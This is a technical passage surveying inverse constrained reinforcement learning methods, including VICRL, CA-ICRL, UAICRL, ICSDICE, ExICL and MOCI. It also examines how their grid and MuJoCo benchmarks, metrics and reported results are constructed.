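The long walk around the water in the two-bridge example is such a case. Suppose the learner already knows that the lower bridge is forbidden. If the walk is allowed, the maximum-entropy model gives a probability of 0.62 that ten demonstrations all use the upper bridge. If the walk is forbidden, that probability is 1. A learner that started with even odds should therefore put the chance that the walk is forbidden at 62% after ten demonstrations and 99% after 100. A learner using maximum likelihood alone would forbid the walk in both cases.

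Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data would remove. In their survey, Liu and colleagues explain that it arises in ICRL when the network has to rate states and actions that appear in neither the demonstrations nor the learner's own trajectories, which together make up its training data. One remedy is to estimate a probability for every possible constraint. Papadimitriou and colleagues did this for small problems by repeatedly sampling candidate sets of forbidden states and checking how well each explained the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues note that this sampling becomes intractable in continuous spaces.

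### A distribution instead of a single rating

VICRL, the variational method from the benchmark paper by Liu and colleagues, replaces the network's single feasibility with a probability distribution over feasibilities. The network $f$ outputs two numbers, which a smooth function makes positive:

$$[b_1, b_2] = \log\big(1+e^{f(s,a)}\big), \qquad \zeta(s,a) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(b_1,b_2).$$

A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1. Its mean is $b_1/(b_1+b_2)$, and for a given mean, it becomes narrower as $b_1+b_2$ grows. Two Beta distributions can therefore agree on the average feasibility and differ greatly in how certain they are:

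| | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean feasibility | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| Share of draws below 0.5 | 2% | 17% |
| 10th percentile | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 30th percentile | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Average of $\log \zeta$ | −0.24 | −0.39 |

Beta(8, 2) has a single peak just below 0.9 and describes an action that is mostly fine. Most draws from Beta(0.8, 0.2) are near 1, with a smaller group near 0, so it describes an action that is probably allowed but might be forbidden.

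Computing the exact distribution over constraints would require adding up every possible constraint. VICRL instead maximizes an evidence lower bound, a standard substitute that is never larger than the log-probability of the data:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\zeta \sim q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid\zeta)\big] \;-\; \sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} D_{KL}\big[q(\zeta\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\zeta)\big].$$

Here $q$ is the network's Beta distribution and $p(\zeta)$ is the prior, a Beta distribution that the designers choose in advance. The first term is the same likelihood that MECL uses, averaged over draws of $\zeta$. The second charges the network for moving away from the prior. With $b_1^0$ and $b_2^0$ for the prior's parameters, each divergence is

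$$\log\frac{\Gamma(b_1+b_2)\,\Gamma(b_1^0)\,\Gamma(b_2^0)}{\Gamma(b_1^0+b_2^0)\,\Gamma(b_1)\,\Gamma(b_2)} + (b_1-b_1^0)\big[\psi(b_1)-\psi(b_1+b_2)\big] + (b_2-b_2^0)\big[\psi(b_2)-\psi(b_1+b_2)\big],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to all positive numbers, and $\psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm. With a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), the charge is 0.79 for Beta(8, 2) and 2.17 for Beta(0.8, 0.2).

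This divergence term replaces the penalty that Anwar and colleagues used to avoid forbidding too much. Like that penalty, a prior with a mean near 1 pulls ratings toward "allowed". Liu and colleagues point out that the divergence also regulates the variance, which the older penalty could not do.

### What the policy does with the spread

To train the policy, VICRL samples a feasibility value from the Beta distribution at each step and sets the cost to one minus that value. Both distributions in the table give a mean cost of 0.2 per step. Over 100 independent steps without discounting, the total cost has a mean of 20 for both, but its standard deviation is 1.2 for Beta(8, 2) and 2.8 for Beta(0.8, 0.2).

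A budget on the average cost depends only on the mean, so it does not make the policy more careful where the network is uncertain. The wider distribution there only makes the cost estimates noisier.

The spread affects the network's training more, because the likelihood contains $\log \zeta$, which falls steeply near zero. On the expert's steps, training raises the average of $\log \zeta$, which favors narrow distributions. On the learner's steps, training lowers that average, either by reducing the mean or by widening the distribution. A wide distribution can therefore arise because the expert and the learner go to different places, even when data are plentiful.

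The objective also has two gaps for a method meant to measure missing data. It has no term for places that neither the expert nor the learner visited, so nothing draws the network back to the prior there. Also, if the sum counts every recorded step, copying each demonstration ten times multiplies both terms by ten, so the best distribution keeps the same width, whereas a true Bayesian calculation would make it narrower.

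### Asking for a level of confidence

Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, similarly criticize earlier Bayesian methods for using the mean constraint, which is not guaranteed to be strict enough and does not respond to the number of demonstrations. Their method, CA-ICRL, lets the user set a confidence level $\xi$, such as 90%, and then looks for a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one.

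CA-ICRL applies the Beta distribution to whole trajectories. The feasibility $\zeta(\tau)$ stands for the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe, and the distribution describes how unsure the learner is about that share. The method replaces the mean with a low percentile:

$$\zeta^*(\tau) = \text{the } (1-\xi)\text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(b_1,b_2).$$

At 90% confidence, a trajectory's rating is the 10th percentile of its distribution. A trajectory with the distribution Beta(8, 2) gets 0.63, and one with Beta(0.8, 0.2) gets 0.30, although their means are equal. The user picks the confidence level, and at 70%, the level in most of the paper's experiments, the ratings are 0.75 and 0.77, so the less certain trajectory gets a slightly higher rating.

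To make the number of demonstrations matter, the network compares each new trajectory with every demonstration separately. Each comparison adds a fraction of a vote for "feasible" and a fraction for "infeasible". The vote totals are $b_1 - 1$ and $b_2 - 1$, following the usual reading of a Beta distribution's parameters as counts. Suppose each demonstration contributes 0.8 of a vote for and 0.2 against. Ten demonstrations give Beta(9, 3), whose 10th percentile is 0.58. A hundred give Beta(81, 21), whose 10th percentile is 0.74, so the constraint loosens with more evidence at the same level of confidence.

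The training loop replaces the feasibility with $\zeta^*$ in both the policy step and the likelihood, and is otherwise close to that of Anwar and colleagues. The quantile has no simple formula, so the method looks it up in a table and estimates its gradient by finite differences.

The pseudocode for the policy step requires the average of $\zeta^*$ to stay below the budget. Since a high $\zeta^*$ means "safe", the limit should apply to $1-\zeta^*$.

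The user can also use this loop to check whether there are enough demonstrations, by setting a minimum reward as well as the confidence level. With few demonstrations the constraint is very strict, so the policy gets little reward. If the reward is below the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and trains again. In a test on a walking robot at 80% confidence, raising the minimum from 1,000 to 2,000 increased the number of demonstrations needed. Instead of collecting more data, the user can accept a lower confidence level.

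The theory does not guarantee that the confidence level affects the learned constraint. The likelihood depends only on $\zeta^*$, so two Beta distributions with the same percentile fit the data equally well, however wide they are. A flexible network could learn the same $\zeta^*$ at every confidence level, in which case raising the level would change nothing. Any real connection between the two has to come from the vote-counting design. The experiments suggest that this design works to some extent, since moving from 30% to 90% confidence with 150 demonstrations reduced both the violations and the reward.

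Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues also check the confidence level against the violation rate, expecting fewer than 20% of trajectories to break the rule at 80% confidence. This held in every robot task except pole balancing. But the two percentages measure different things, and the 20% would apply to the average over many repetitions of the whole experiment. In any one repetition, a policy that obeys the learned constraint never breaks the rule if the constraint is strict enough, and may break it on every run if the constraint is too loose. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee zero violations and assumes that experts never make mistakes.

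Comparing every learner trajectory with every demonstration is also slow. The robot experiments took an average of 80 hours on two A100 GPUs, and the method scales poorly to very large sets of demonstrations.

### Separating random outcomes from missing data

More demonstrations cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from random outcomes. For example, a robot on a slippery floor will sometimes slide into an obstacle even if its map is perfect. Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that earlier methods handled either random outcomes or missing data, but never both. Their method, UAICRL, changes the policy step to handle randomness and the constraint step to handle missing data.

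In the policy step, UAICRL limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs, instead of the average over all runs. Xu and Liu mainly use the worst quarter. Suppose a route has a cost of 1 in 5% of runs and no cost in the rest. Its average cost is 0.05, which is within a budget of 0.1. Its average over the worst quarter is 0.2, which exceeds that budget. The route would meet the budget under this measure only if at most 2.5% of runs had a cost of 1.

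To compute this, the method needs the whole distribution of future costs, not just its mean. A network predicts a set of quantiles for the total cost from each state onward. It is trained to make these predictions match the cost of the next step plus the discounted distribution of future costs from the following state. A multiplier then raises or lowers the penalty, as in PPO-Lagrangian.

Xu and Liu justify the change by noting that human experts are often risk-averse, so a learner that accounts only for the average cannot reproduce their behavior. This mismatch can also distort the learned constraint. If experts stay two cells away from a hole because they might slip, and the learner walks along its edge, the update will tend to forbid the edge as well as the hole. In a grid world with known constraints, the ordinary policy moved left past a forbidden area, while the risk-averse one moved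 diagonally away from it. On HalfCheetah with the true constraint, the risk-averse version usually had fewer violations but was sometimes too cautious to earn much reward.

For missing data, UAICRL measures how much different versions of the constraint network disagree. It creates $M$ versions with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If version $m$ gives a trajectory a feasibility of $\zeta_m$, and $\bar\zeta$ is the average, the measure is

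$$I = H(\bar\zeta) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(\zeta_m),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. If two versions both answer 0.5, the entropies are equal and $I$ is zero. If one answers 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each version is fairly sure of itself, and $I$ is 0.37. Only the second case shows that the data have failed to settle the question.

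UAICRL reduces this disagreement by generating extra training trajectories. It trains one generator on the expert's trajectories and another on the learner's. Both are generative flow networks, which sample many different trajectories that lead to a rewarded outcome. UAICRL labels the expert generator's trajectories as allowed and the learner generator's as forbidden. The training objective also includes an entropy bonus for unfamiliar trajectories, which pushes their feasibility toward 0.5.

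On a grid, these extra routes removed some false prohibitions that the method of Anwar and colleagues had learned. However, the generators receive a reward only for ending where a recorded trajectory ended. A generated route could therefore cross a forbidden cell on its way to the expert's goal and still enter the training set as an allowed route. UAICRL had the lowest violation rate of five methods in all six of the paper's grid tests, though its rate ranged from 7% to 38%.

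### Learning from recordings alone

All three methods let the learner experiment in a simulator. When there is no simulator and real trials are dangerous or expensive, the learner has only recorded demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE for this setting.

ICSDICE works with visitation distributions, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state. Let $\rho^\pi$ be the distribution of a policy $\pi$ and $\rho^E$ that of the expert. The method looks for distributions that earn more than the expert's:

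$$\big\{\rho^\pi : \mathbb{E}_{\rho^\pi}[r(s,a)] > \mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}[r(s,a)]\big\}.$$

Quan and colleagues call these superior distributions. If the expert is optimal under a hard constraint, each such distribution must include at least one forbidden state-action pair, by the same argument that Zhang and colleagues apply to their alternative action sequences. According to the survey, the learner assigns a cost in each superior distribution to at least one pair that is absent from the demonstrations.

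This answers whether an unvisited place is forbidden or useless. In the two-bridge example, always taking the lower bridge earns 2 while the expert earns 1, so something on that bridge must be forbidden. Always taking the long walk earns −2, so its absence from the demonstrations is not evidence that it is forbidden. A mixture of the lower bridge and the walk could still earn more than the expert, but a cost on the bridge is enough to explain why the expert avoids that mixture. Quan and colleagues add a preference for sparse constraints, which should leave the walk allowed.

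Without a simulator, ICSDICE has to find the better distributions inside the recordings. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r(s,a)] - \beta_r\, D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho^O),$$

where $\rho^O$ is the visitation distribution of all the recordings, $D_f$ measures how far $\rho$ departs from it, and $\beta_r$ sets the strength of that penalty. Further conditions require $\rho$ to be consistent with the transition probabilities and to avoid every pair that currently has a cost. The penalty stops the method from trusting guesses about places with no data.

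This is also why the expert's recordings are not enough. If no trajectory in the data crosses the lower bridge, the data cannot support a distribution that uses it, so the method cannot identify the bridge as forbidden.

Quan and colleagues report that ICSDICE recovered constraints more accurately than the other methods they tested and worked in high-dimensional environments. In later maze tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, it located the obstacles less accurately than CF-KKT. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) notes that existing distribution correction estimation methods, the family ICSDICE belongs to, either assume strict data coverage or add regularization that limits their performance. That paper is about imitating an expert, but ICSDICE uses the same kind of regularization.

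### Returning several constraints

If several constraints explain the recordings equally well, a method can return more than one. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents ExICL, which produces a varied set of constraints under which the expert's behavior would be optimal. The user then picks one using knowledge of the task. In the two-bridge example, one constraint might forbid only the lower bridge and another might also forbid the walk. A hiker in a hurry could choose the first, and the operator of an expensive robot might prefer the second.

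Finding many constraints is expensive if the method has to train a policy to test each one. ExICL avoids this with a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many image programs, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps. Zhao and colleagues train it once on recordings from experts and non-experts, so that it learns the distribution $p(\tau)$ of recorded trajectories. To test a constraint, they steer the generator toward

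$$\tilde p(\tau) \;\propto\; p(\tau)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_t \big[r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big]\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is again a multiplier for the cost. Suppose the recordings contain the faster route A and the expert's route B equally often, with rewards of 2 and 1. With no constraint, the steered generator produces B 27% of the time. If the candidate constraint subtracts 5 from the score of A, the generator produces B 98% of the time, which matches an expert who always takes B. The candidate passes without any retraining of the generator.

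The generator works on noisy, half-finished trajectories, so the constraint network must also rate those. Zhao and colleagues therefore add noise to the demonstrations and the generated trajectories before each constraint update. Once a constraint passes the test, another term in the objective rewards the network for rating state-action pairs differently from the constraints already found, while still allowing most pairs.

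Zhao and colleagues report that, in navigation, locomotion and driving tasks, ExICL inferred more accurate and more varied constraints than other methods and trained faster. However, it returns only a sample of the possible constraints, which can miss the true one even when the sample is varied. A user who does not know the true constraint may also have little basis for choosing between the candidates. Like ICSDICE, ExICL depends on non-expert recordings.

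### Experts with different goals or different rules

Demonstrations from people with different goals can provide evidence that one expert cannot, because a place that is useless for one task may be useful for another. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* uses this to learn one constraint from several tasks whose rewards are known. Suppose a second expert starts on the far side of the water, where the long walk is the quickest way to the goal. If this expert takes the walk, it must be allowed. If this expert also avoids the walk and gets less reward as a result, the walk is much more likely to be forbidden. Using several tasks therefore reduces the tendency to forbid everything a single expert did not do.

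When demonstrations from several people are mixed, the learner may not know which person wanted what. MOCI, a method Shah and colleagues published in May 2026 for such data, repeats these steps.

1. For each trajectory, calculate the probability that it came from each type. If a path has a likelihood of 0.02 under "prefers grass" and 0.005 under "prefers rocks", and both types are equally common, the probabilities are 80% and 20%.
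2. Update each type's reward weights, counting each trajectory in proportion to those probabilities.
3. Run the greedy search for forbidden cells, scoring each candidate by the likelihood of the whole set.

On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI had a constraint mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood search and 0.36 for the neural network method of Anwar and colleagues. If a map marks cells only as allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.25 means about six of the 25 cells are wrong, and 0.027 means less than one is.

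Separating the experts accounts for little of this gain. Shah and colleagues repeated the test 50 times with one assumed type of expert and with two, on data that came from two. The average error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, though the two-type version fit the trajectories slightly better. MOCI's advantage probably also comes from learning the reward weights instead of taking them as given. False prohibitions were most common with a single demonstration and became rarer with more.

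MOCI assumes that all experts obey the same rules. When they don't, a single constraint can be wrong for all of them. Suppose half the experts may cross region X and always take the faster route A, while the other half may not and always take route B. Each route then makes up half of the pooled data, so a network trained by maximum likelihood without a penalty would give X a feasibility of 0.37, the value at which both routes are equally likely. This is too low for the experts who may cross X and too high for those who may not.

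In 2023, Qiao and colleagues proposed a method for learning from unlabeled demonstrations by several types of expert. It uses a density estimator to sort the trajectories by type of expert, then learns a separate constraint and policy for each type. In their experiments on grids and continuous tasks, it recovered the constraints more accurately than methods that assume a single type of expert. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists it among methods for multiple agents.

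## How the benchmarks are built and what they measure

Nobody knows the exact constraints that real experts follow, so nobody can check how accurately a method has learned them. Gaurav and colleagues had no true constraint to compare with for recorded highway driving, so they could only plot the learned one and judge whether it looked reasonable.

For each environment in their benchmark, Liu and colleagues choose a constraint, train an expert to obey it, and give the learner only the reward and the expert's trajectories. Because they know the true constraint, they can score the result. Earlier researchers usually added a constraint to an existing environment and produced the expert data by hand, which made it unclear how much the quality of the data affected the results.

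### Making the demonstrations

The designers produce the demonstrations for each task as follows.

1. Define a true cost that is 1 whenever a state and action break the rule, and 0 otherwise.
2. Train an expert on the reward and this cost with PPO-Lagrangian. On the grids, a version of policy iteration, which works through every cell in turn, takes its place.
3. Run the trained expert and check each trajectory against the rule.
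4. Discard any trajectory that breaks the rule, and continue until there are enough compliant ones.
5. Give the compliant trajectories to the learner and withhold the cost.

PPO-Lagrangian limits violations only on average, so the trained expert may still break the rule sometimes. The fourth step discards those runs, which makes the demonstrations look like the work of an expert under a hard constraint. In environments with random outcomes, discarding them also hides violations that happen by chance. If an expert takes a shortcut that accidentally breaks the rule 30% of the time, the learner sees only the other 70% of runs, in which the shortcut looks safe.

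The filter does not check whether the expert earned as much reward as it could. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstrations may not be optimal, and in some of the easier environments the ICRL methods outperformed the PPO-Lagrangian agent that knew the true constraint. A poorly trained expert may fail to visit a rewarding place because it never learned to get there, and the learner may then wrongly infer that the place is forbidden.

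The benchmark also has harder versions of the robot tasks. In one set, the designers add random actions to the expert's behavior until 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations contain a violation. In another, they add random noise to the robot's motion at every step.

### The grids and the robots

The grid environment has four maps of 7 by 7 cells, each with a start, a target and some forbidden cells. Each map is small enough that a researcher can compare the learned constraint with the true one by eye. Liu and colleagues use the grids to test whether a method recovers the least restrictive constraint that explains the demonstrations, which can differ from the true constraint. For example, if the designers forbid a corner cell that no sensible route crosses, the least restrictive constraint still allows that cell, which counts as a mistake in a comparison with the true map.

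The five robot tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, $x$ is the robot's position along one axis.

| Task | Numbers in the observation | Numbers in the action | Allowed positions | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked HalfCheetah | 18 | 6 | $x \ge -3$ | 1,000 |
| Blocked Ant | 113 | 8 | $x \ge -3$ | 500 |
| Blocked Walker | 18 | 6 | $x \ge -3$ | 500 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 10 | 2 | $x \le 0.5$ | 500 |
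| Biased Pendulum | 4 | 1 | $x \ge -0.015$ | 100 |

The HalfCheetah and Ant tasks follow those of Anwar and colleagues. HalfCheetah, Walker and Swimmer earn reward for the distance they cover in each step, minus a penalty for large actions. Ant also gets a bonus for staying balanced. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which reuses these tasks, points out that each robot moves more easily in one direction, which the constraint always blocks.

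Liu and colleagues set the thresholds by comparing an ordinary PPO agent that did not know the constraint with a PPO-Lagrangian agent that did. A threshold is suitable if the PPO agent breaks it to earn more reward, while the PPO-Lagrangian agent obeys it and usually earns less. A wall too far away for any robot to reach would be unsuitable, because an expert's trajectories would look the same with or without it.

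This selection makes the tests workable, but also easier than inferring a real expert's rules. The benchmark contains only constraints that block a more rewarding option, like the lower bridge in the two-bridge example. Real experts presumably also follow rules that rarely reduce their reward, so a good benchmark score probably overstates how many of their rules the method would recover.

### Biased Pendulum

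In Biased Pendulum, the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 100 steps, and the episode ends early if the pole falls. Each step earns a reward of 0.1 when the cart is at or to the right of zero. The reward rises as the cart moves left, reaches 1 at $x = -0.01$ and stays at 1 beyond that. The hidden rule forbids moving left of $x = -0.015$.

The best legal place to balance is therefore a strip 0.005 wide, between −0.015 and −0.01. Balancing there for a whole episode earns 100, ignoring the time it takes to arrive, while balancing to the right of zero earns 10. Liu and colleagues expect an agent that has found the true threshold to settle in the strip. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal as balancing to the right of zero, at a lower reward. The reward expected of a successful agent therefore differs by a factor of ten between the two papers.

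An expert in the strip loses almost no reward by obeying the rule, since the reward is no higher farther left. The maximum-entropy model can still detect the boundary, because it predicts that an unconstrained agent would spread out over all the equally good positions. A method such as CF-KKT, which searches for alternatives that earn more than the expert, would find hardly any.

The following table shows how five imaginary policies would score on this task. Each cart starts in the region where it balances.

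| Behavior of the cart | Violation rate | Reward before the first violation | Violating steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the strip | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Stays to the right of zero | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Drops the pole after 5 steps, to the right of zero | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stays in the strip, but crosses the line for one step after 60 steps | 100% | 60 | 1 |
| Stays beyond the line for the whole episode | 100% | 0 | 100 |

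### Scores for the policy

The violation rate is the share of trajectories that break the true constraint at least once. The first three policies in the table all have the same perfect score, although only one does the task well. A HalfCheetah that never moves also has a violation rate of zero. In practice, too, policies sometimes have few violations because they fail at the task. Zhang and colleagues tested an imitation method called IQ-Learn in one of their mazes, where it spent only 0.1% of its time steps in forbidden places but reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points.

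The violation rate also counts an episode with one violation the same as an episode full of them, and it depends on episode length. If a policy has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step, its violation rate is about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Rates measured on Biased Pendulum and HalfCheetah are therefore not comparable.

Feasible reward reveals inactive policies, but Liu and colleagues define it in two ways. In their description of the metrics, it is the reward an agent collects before its first violation. In the captions of their figures and result tables, it is the reward from trajectories with no violation. Suppose a pendulum policy earns 100 without a violation in half of its episodes and violates the constraint after earning 60 in the other half. The first definition gives an average of 80. The second gives 100 if the violating episodes are excluded and 50 if they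 count as zero.

If feasible reward excludes episodes that violate the constraint, a policy that breaks the constraint in 99 runs out of 100 can still get a perfect score from the remaining run. If feasible reward instead stops counting at the first violation and rewards can be negative, an agent that is losing reward can improve its score by breaking the constraint early.

Anwar et al. and Zhang et al. instead count the time steps that break the rule. This count distinguishes brief violations from long ones but doesn't show how they are distributed across runs. An average of 50 violations per 1,000-step run could mean that every run breaks the rule for 50 steps, or that one run in 20 breaks it throughout. The violation rate, which is the share of runs with any violation, would be 100% in the first case and 5% in the second, so it helps to report both numbers.

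Gaurav and colleagues also measure how closely the learner's visits match the expert's, with a score they call normalized accrual dissimilarity. They divide the space into cells, count how often the expert and the learner visit each cell, and scale each set of counts to sum to one. The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two resulting distributions, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work here means the amount moved times the distance it moves. If the expert spends all its time at position 1 and the learner spends half its time at 1 and half at 3, the Wasserstein distance is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

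The visit distance can penalize a learner for taking a different but equally good and legal route. It can also favor a worse constraint. On HalfCheetah, Gaurav and colleagues found that MECL matched the expert's visits more closely than their own method did, even though MECL's constraint was less accurate.

All of these scores describe the policy, but Liu and colleagues also use them to judge the learned constraint, checking whether a policy trained on it earns high reward with few violations. A correct constraint can fail this check if the policy is trained poorly, and a wrong one can pass. In Biased Pendulum, for example, a network that forbids everything outside the strip can still produce a perfect policy if the cart starts inside it.

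### Scores for the constraint

The constraint mean squared error compares the two constraint functions directly. With $G$ for a set of evenly spaced states and actions, $\hat c$ for the learned cost and $c^*$ for the true one, it is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(s,a)\in G}\big(\hat c(s,a)-c^*(s,a)\big)^2 .$$

The error is hard to interpret without a baseline. For Ant and HalfCheetah, Gaurav and colleagues check 101 positions from −5 to 5 and forbid the 40 positions below −1. The error would be 0.40 for a network that allows every position, 0.60 for one that forbids every position, and 0.25 for one that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere.

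Equal errors can also have very different consequences. If a network outputs only 0 or 1 but places the wall half a unit off, it gets 5 of the 101 positions wrong and has an error of 0.05. Another network might place the wall correctly but output 0.22 at every allowed position and 0.78 at every forbidden one, which also gives an error of 0.05. The metric also gives positions near the wall, where mistakes affect behavior, the same weight as positions that no policy would visit.

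This score is practical only when the constraint depends on a few inputs. Gaurav and colleagues gave the constraint networks for their robot tasks a single coordinate. Networks in the original suite receive the full observation, which for Ant has 113 numbers, and an even grid over that many dimensions has too many points to check. Liu and colleagues instead plot the average learned cost as the relevant coordinate changes. These plots can show a misplaced wall, but they don't provide a single number for comparing methods, and averaging can hide mistakes that depend on the other inputs.

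The overlap ratio that Zhang and colleagues used to score constraints in their mazes ignores the cells that both maps allow, so a large empty area cannot improve the score as it can with mean squared error. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, show false positives and false negatives separately for an obstacle learned from demonstrations by a seven-joint robot arm. This distinction is useful because allowing a collision is usually worse than forbidding a safe detour.

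Even when the rule is known, it is not always clear what the learned map should look like. A cart heading for a wall at 2 metres per second that can slow down by 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop. If it is only 1.5 metres away, it has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can no longer avoid doing so. A good expert never enters that state, so a learner has reason to forbid it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) is about this effect. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which a system cannot avoid entering a forbidden region, and its size depends on how quickly the system can brake or turn. In the paper's experiments, a robot navigates around a circular obstacle, with separate sets of demonstrations for agile and non-agile motion.

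If the true constraint is the wall alone, the mean squared error penalizes the network for also forbidding states from which the agent can no longer avoid the wall. Zhang and colleagues score their maze maps at zero velocity, which largely avoids this problem because a stationary agent can stay where it is. But their score does not test what the network has learned about moving agents.

### Test environments since the benchmark

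Later papers have reused many of the robot tasks. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth chose them for *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because Liu and colleagues had designed them specifically for constraint inference. But tasks with the same name can have different rules. Gaurav and colleagues moved the wall for Ant and HalfCheetah from −3 to −1 to make the task harder, so their results are not directly comparable with those from the original suite.

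In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues list ten robot tasks. Five limit position, three limit the angle or speed of a leg, and two limit the speed of the whole robot. A robot can obey a position limit by turning around, after which the limit no longer affects it. But a speed limit, such as 0.5 for the Ant robot, applies at every step, so the whole demonstration contains evidence of it. The survey also describes versions of the tasks with random noise or with adversarial noise, which works against the robot.

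In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, the agent controls its acceleration. The obstacles include a disk and a zigzag, so the learner has to find a shape instead of a single threshold. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of recordings from the ICSDICE experiments. According to the survey, results in this offline setting depend heavily on the mix of expert, rule-breaking and merely inefficient trajectories in the recordings.

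Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their 2026 method on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety tasks with built-in costs. Point Goal requires moving among obstacles, and Point Circle requires staying within boundaries. In the other two, a car has to press buttons or push an object. No public human demonstrations existed for these tasks, so they recorded people steering with a keyboard. They scored every method only on its average reward and cost over 40 test episodes, not on any constraint it learned.

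Human demonstrations are a more realistic test, but they break the assumption that the expert is optimal. On Point Goal, the demonstrators earned a reward of 11 and an unconstrained agent earned 27. The constraints may account for part of that gap and clumsy steering for the rest, but the learner cannot separate the two. On the pushing task, the demonstrators earned 7.5 with no cost, while the unconstrained agent earned 1.5 with a cost of 245. That agent broke the constraints without earning more than the humans because it had not learned the task well. A poor result on this task may reflect a method's weakness at pushing objects more than its weakness at inferring constraints.

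Reporting reward and cost separately also doesn't settle which method is best. On the button task, VICRL had the lowest cost of the learning methods, at 35, but its reward was −14, compared with 14 for the humans. Papadopoulos and Vouros preferred their own method, which had twice the cost but a higher reward, −4. VICRL would be the best learning method if only safety mattered, but by that standard a car that stayed still in a safe place would also do well.

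### Constraints that remain untested

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark mostly tests linear constraints, and they left curved boundaries and image inputs to future work. Zhang and colleagues have since tested curved boundaries in simulation, and Qiu and colleagues have tested nonlinear constraints both in simulation and on hardware. Qiu and colleagues, however, use a different type of model and can request new demonstrations from chosen starting points. All the tasks described here use numerical observations, not camera images.

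The constraints in these suites depend almost entirely on the current state. The main exception is one of Gaurav and colleagues' pole-balancing tasks, which forbids pushing the cart right when it is far to the right and pushing it left when it is far to the left. None of the tasks has a rule that depends on the past, such as a limit on total energy use. The expert and the learner share the same reward in the main suite, so that suite does not test what happens when the written reward is slightly wrong.

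Liu and colleagues note in their survey that researchers had mostly studied fixed constraints rather than ones that change over time, such as when obstacles move. They also list two open problems, which are handling competing agents, such as drivers in heavy traffic, and learning soft constraints from recordings alone. They add that most tests took place in simulation and that few had examined whether the learned constraints work on real machines.

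## How learned constraints compare with the true ones on grids and robots

Liu and colleagues trained their four methods on each of the five robot tasks with five random seeds. In the table below, the first number is the average feasible reward, and the percentage is the violation rate.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GACL | 3,478 (0%) | 7,214 (0%) | 0.85 (100%) | 28 (0%) | 578 (42%) |
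| BC2L | 870 (47%) | 11,956 (0%) | 5.73 (58%) | 49 (0%) | 142 (84%) |
| MECL | 3,025 (40%) | 8,546 (0%) | 1.02 (73%) | 127 (19%) | 64 (88%) |
| VICRL | 3,806 (0%) | 13,670 (2%) | 6.64 (39%) | 93 (7%) | 191 (59%) |

VICRL had the lowest average violation rate over the five tasks, at 21%, compared with 28% for GACL, 38% for BC2L and 44% for MECL. It never broke the rule on HalfCheetah, and it earned the most reward on three of the tasks. But it broke the rule in 39% of runs on Pendulum and 59% on Swimmer. On Swimmer, GACL had fewer violations and three times VICRL's reward, while MECL broke the rule in 88% of runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently better than the others.

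The benchmark paper attributes VICRL's results to the method's distribution over constraints, which is said to make the policy satisfy every sampled constraint and therefore act cautiously. This explanation is doubtful because a budget on the average cost ignores the distribution's spread. The paper does not compare VICRL with a version that has the same mean and no spread, so the cause of VICRL's lead is unclear.

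The two scores in each cell also affect each other. On Pendulum, GACL earned a reward of 0.85 even though all its runs violated the constraint, so the table must include reward earned before a violation. A method that violates the constraint early therefore also loses reward. Each step on Pendulum earns at least 0.1, so GACL's cart must have violated the constraint within about eight steps of a 100-step episode.

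### Safe policies that do little

Liu and colleagues also trained an agent that knew the true constraint, but they show its results only as training curves, so the gap between this agent and the four methods is hard to state exactly. In those curves, the agent learns to stay in the allowed region and usually earns less reward than an agent that ignores the constraint.

In Pendulum, a cart that balances safely to the right of zero earns a reward of 10, which is a rough yardstick for the four methods. VICRL had the best score, but it averaged only 6.64.

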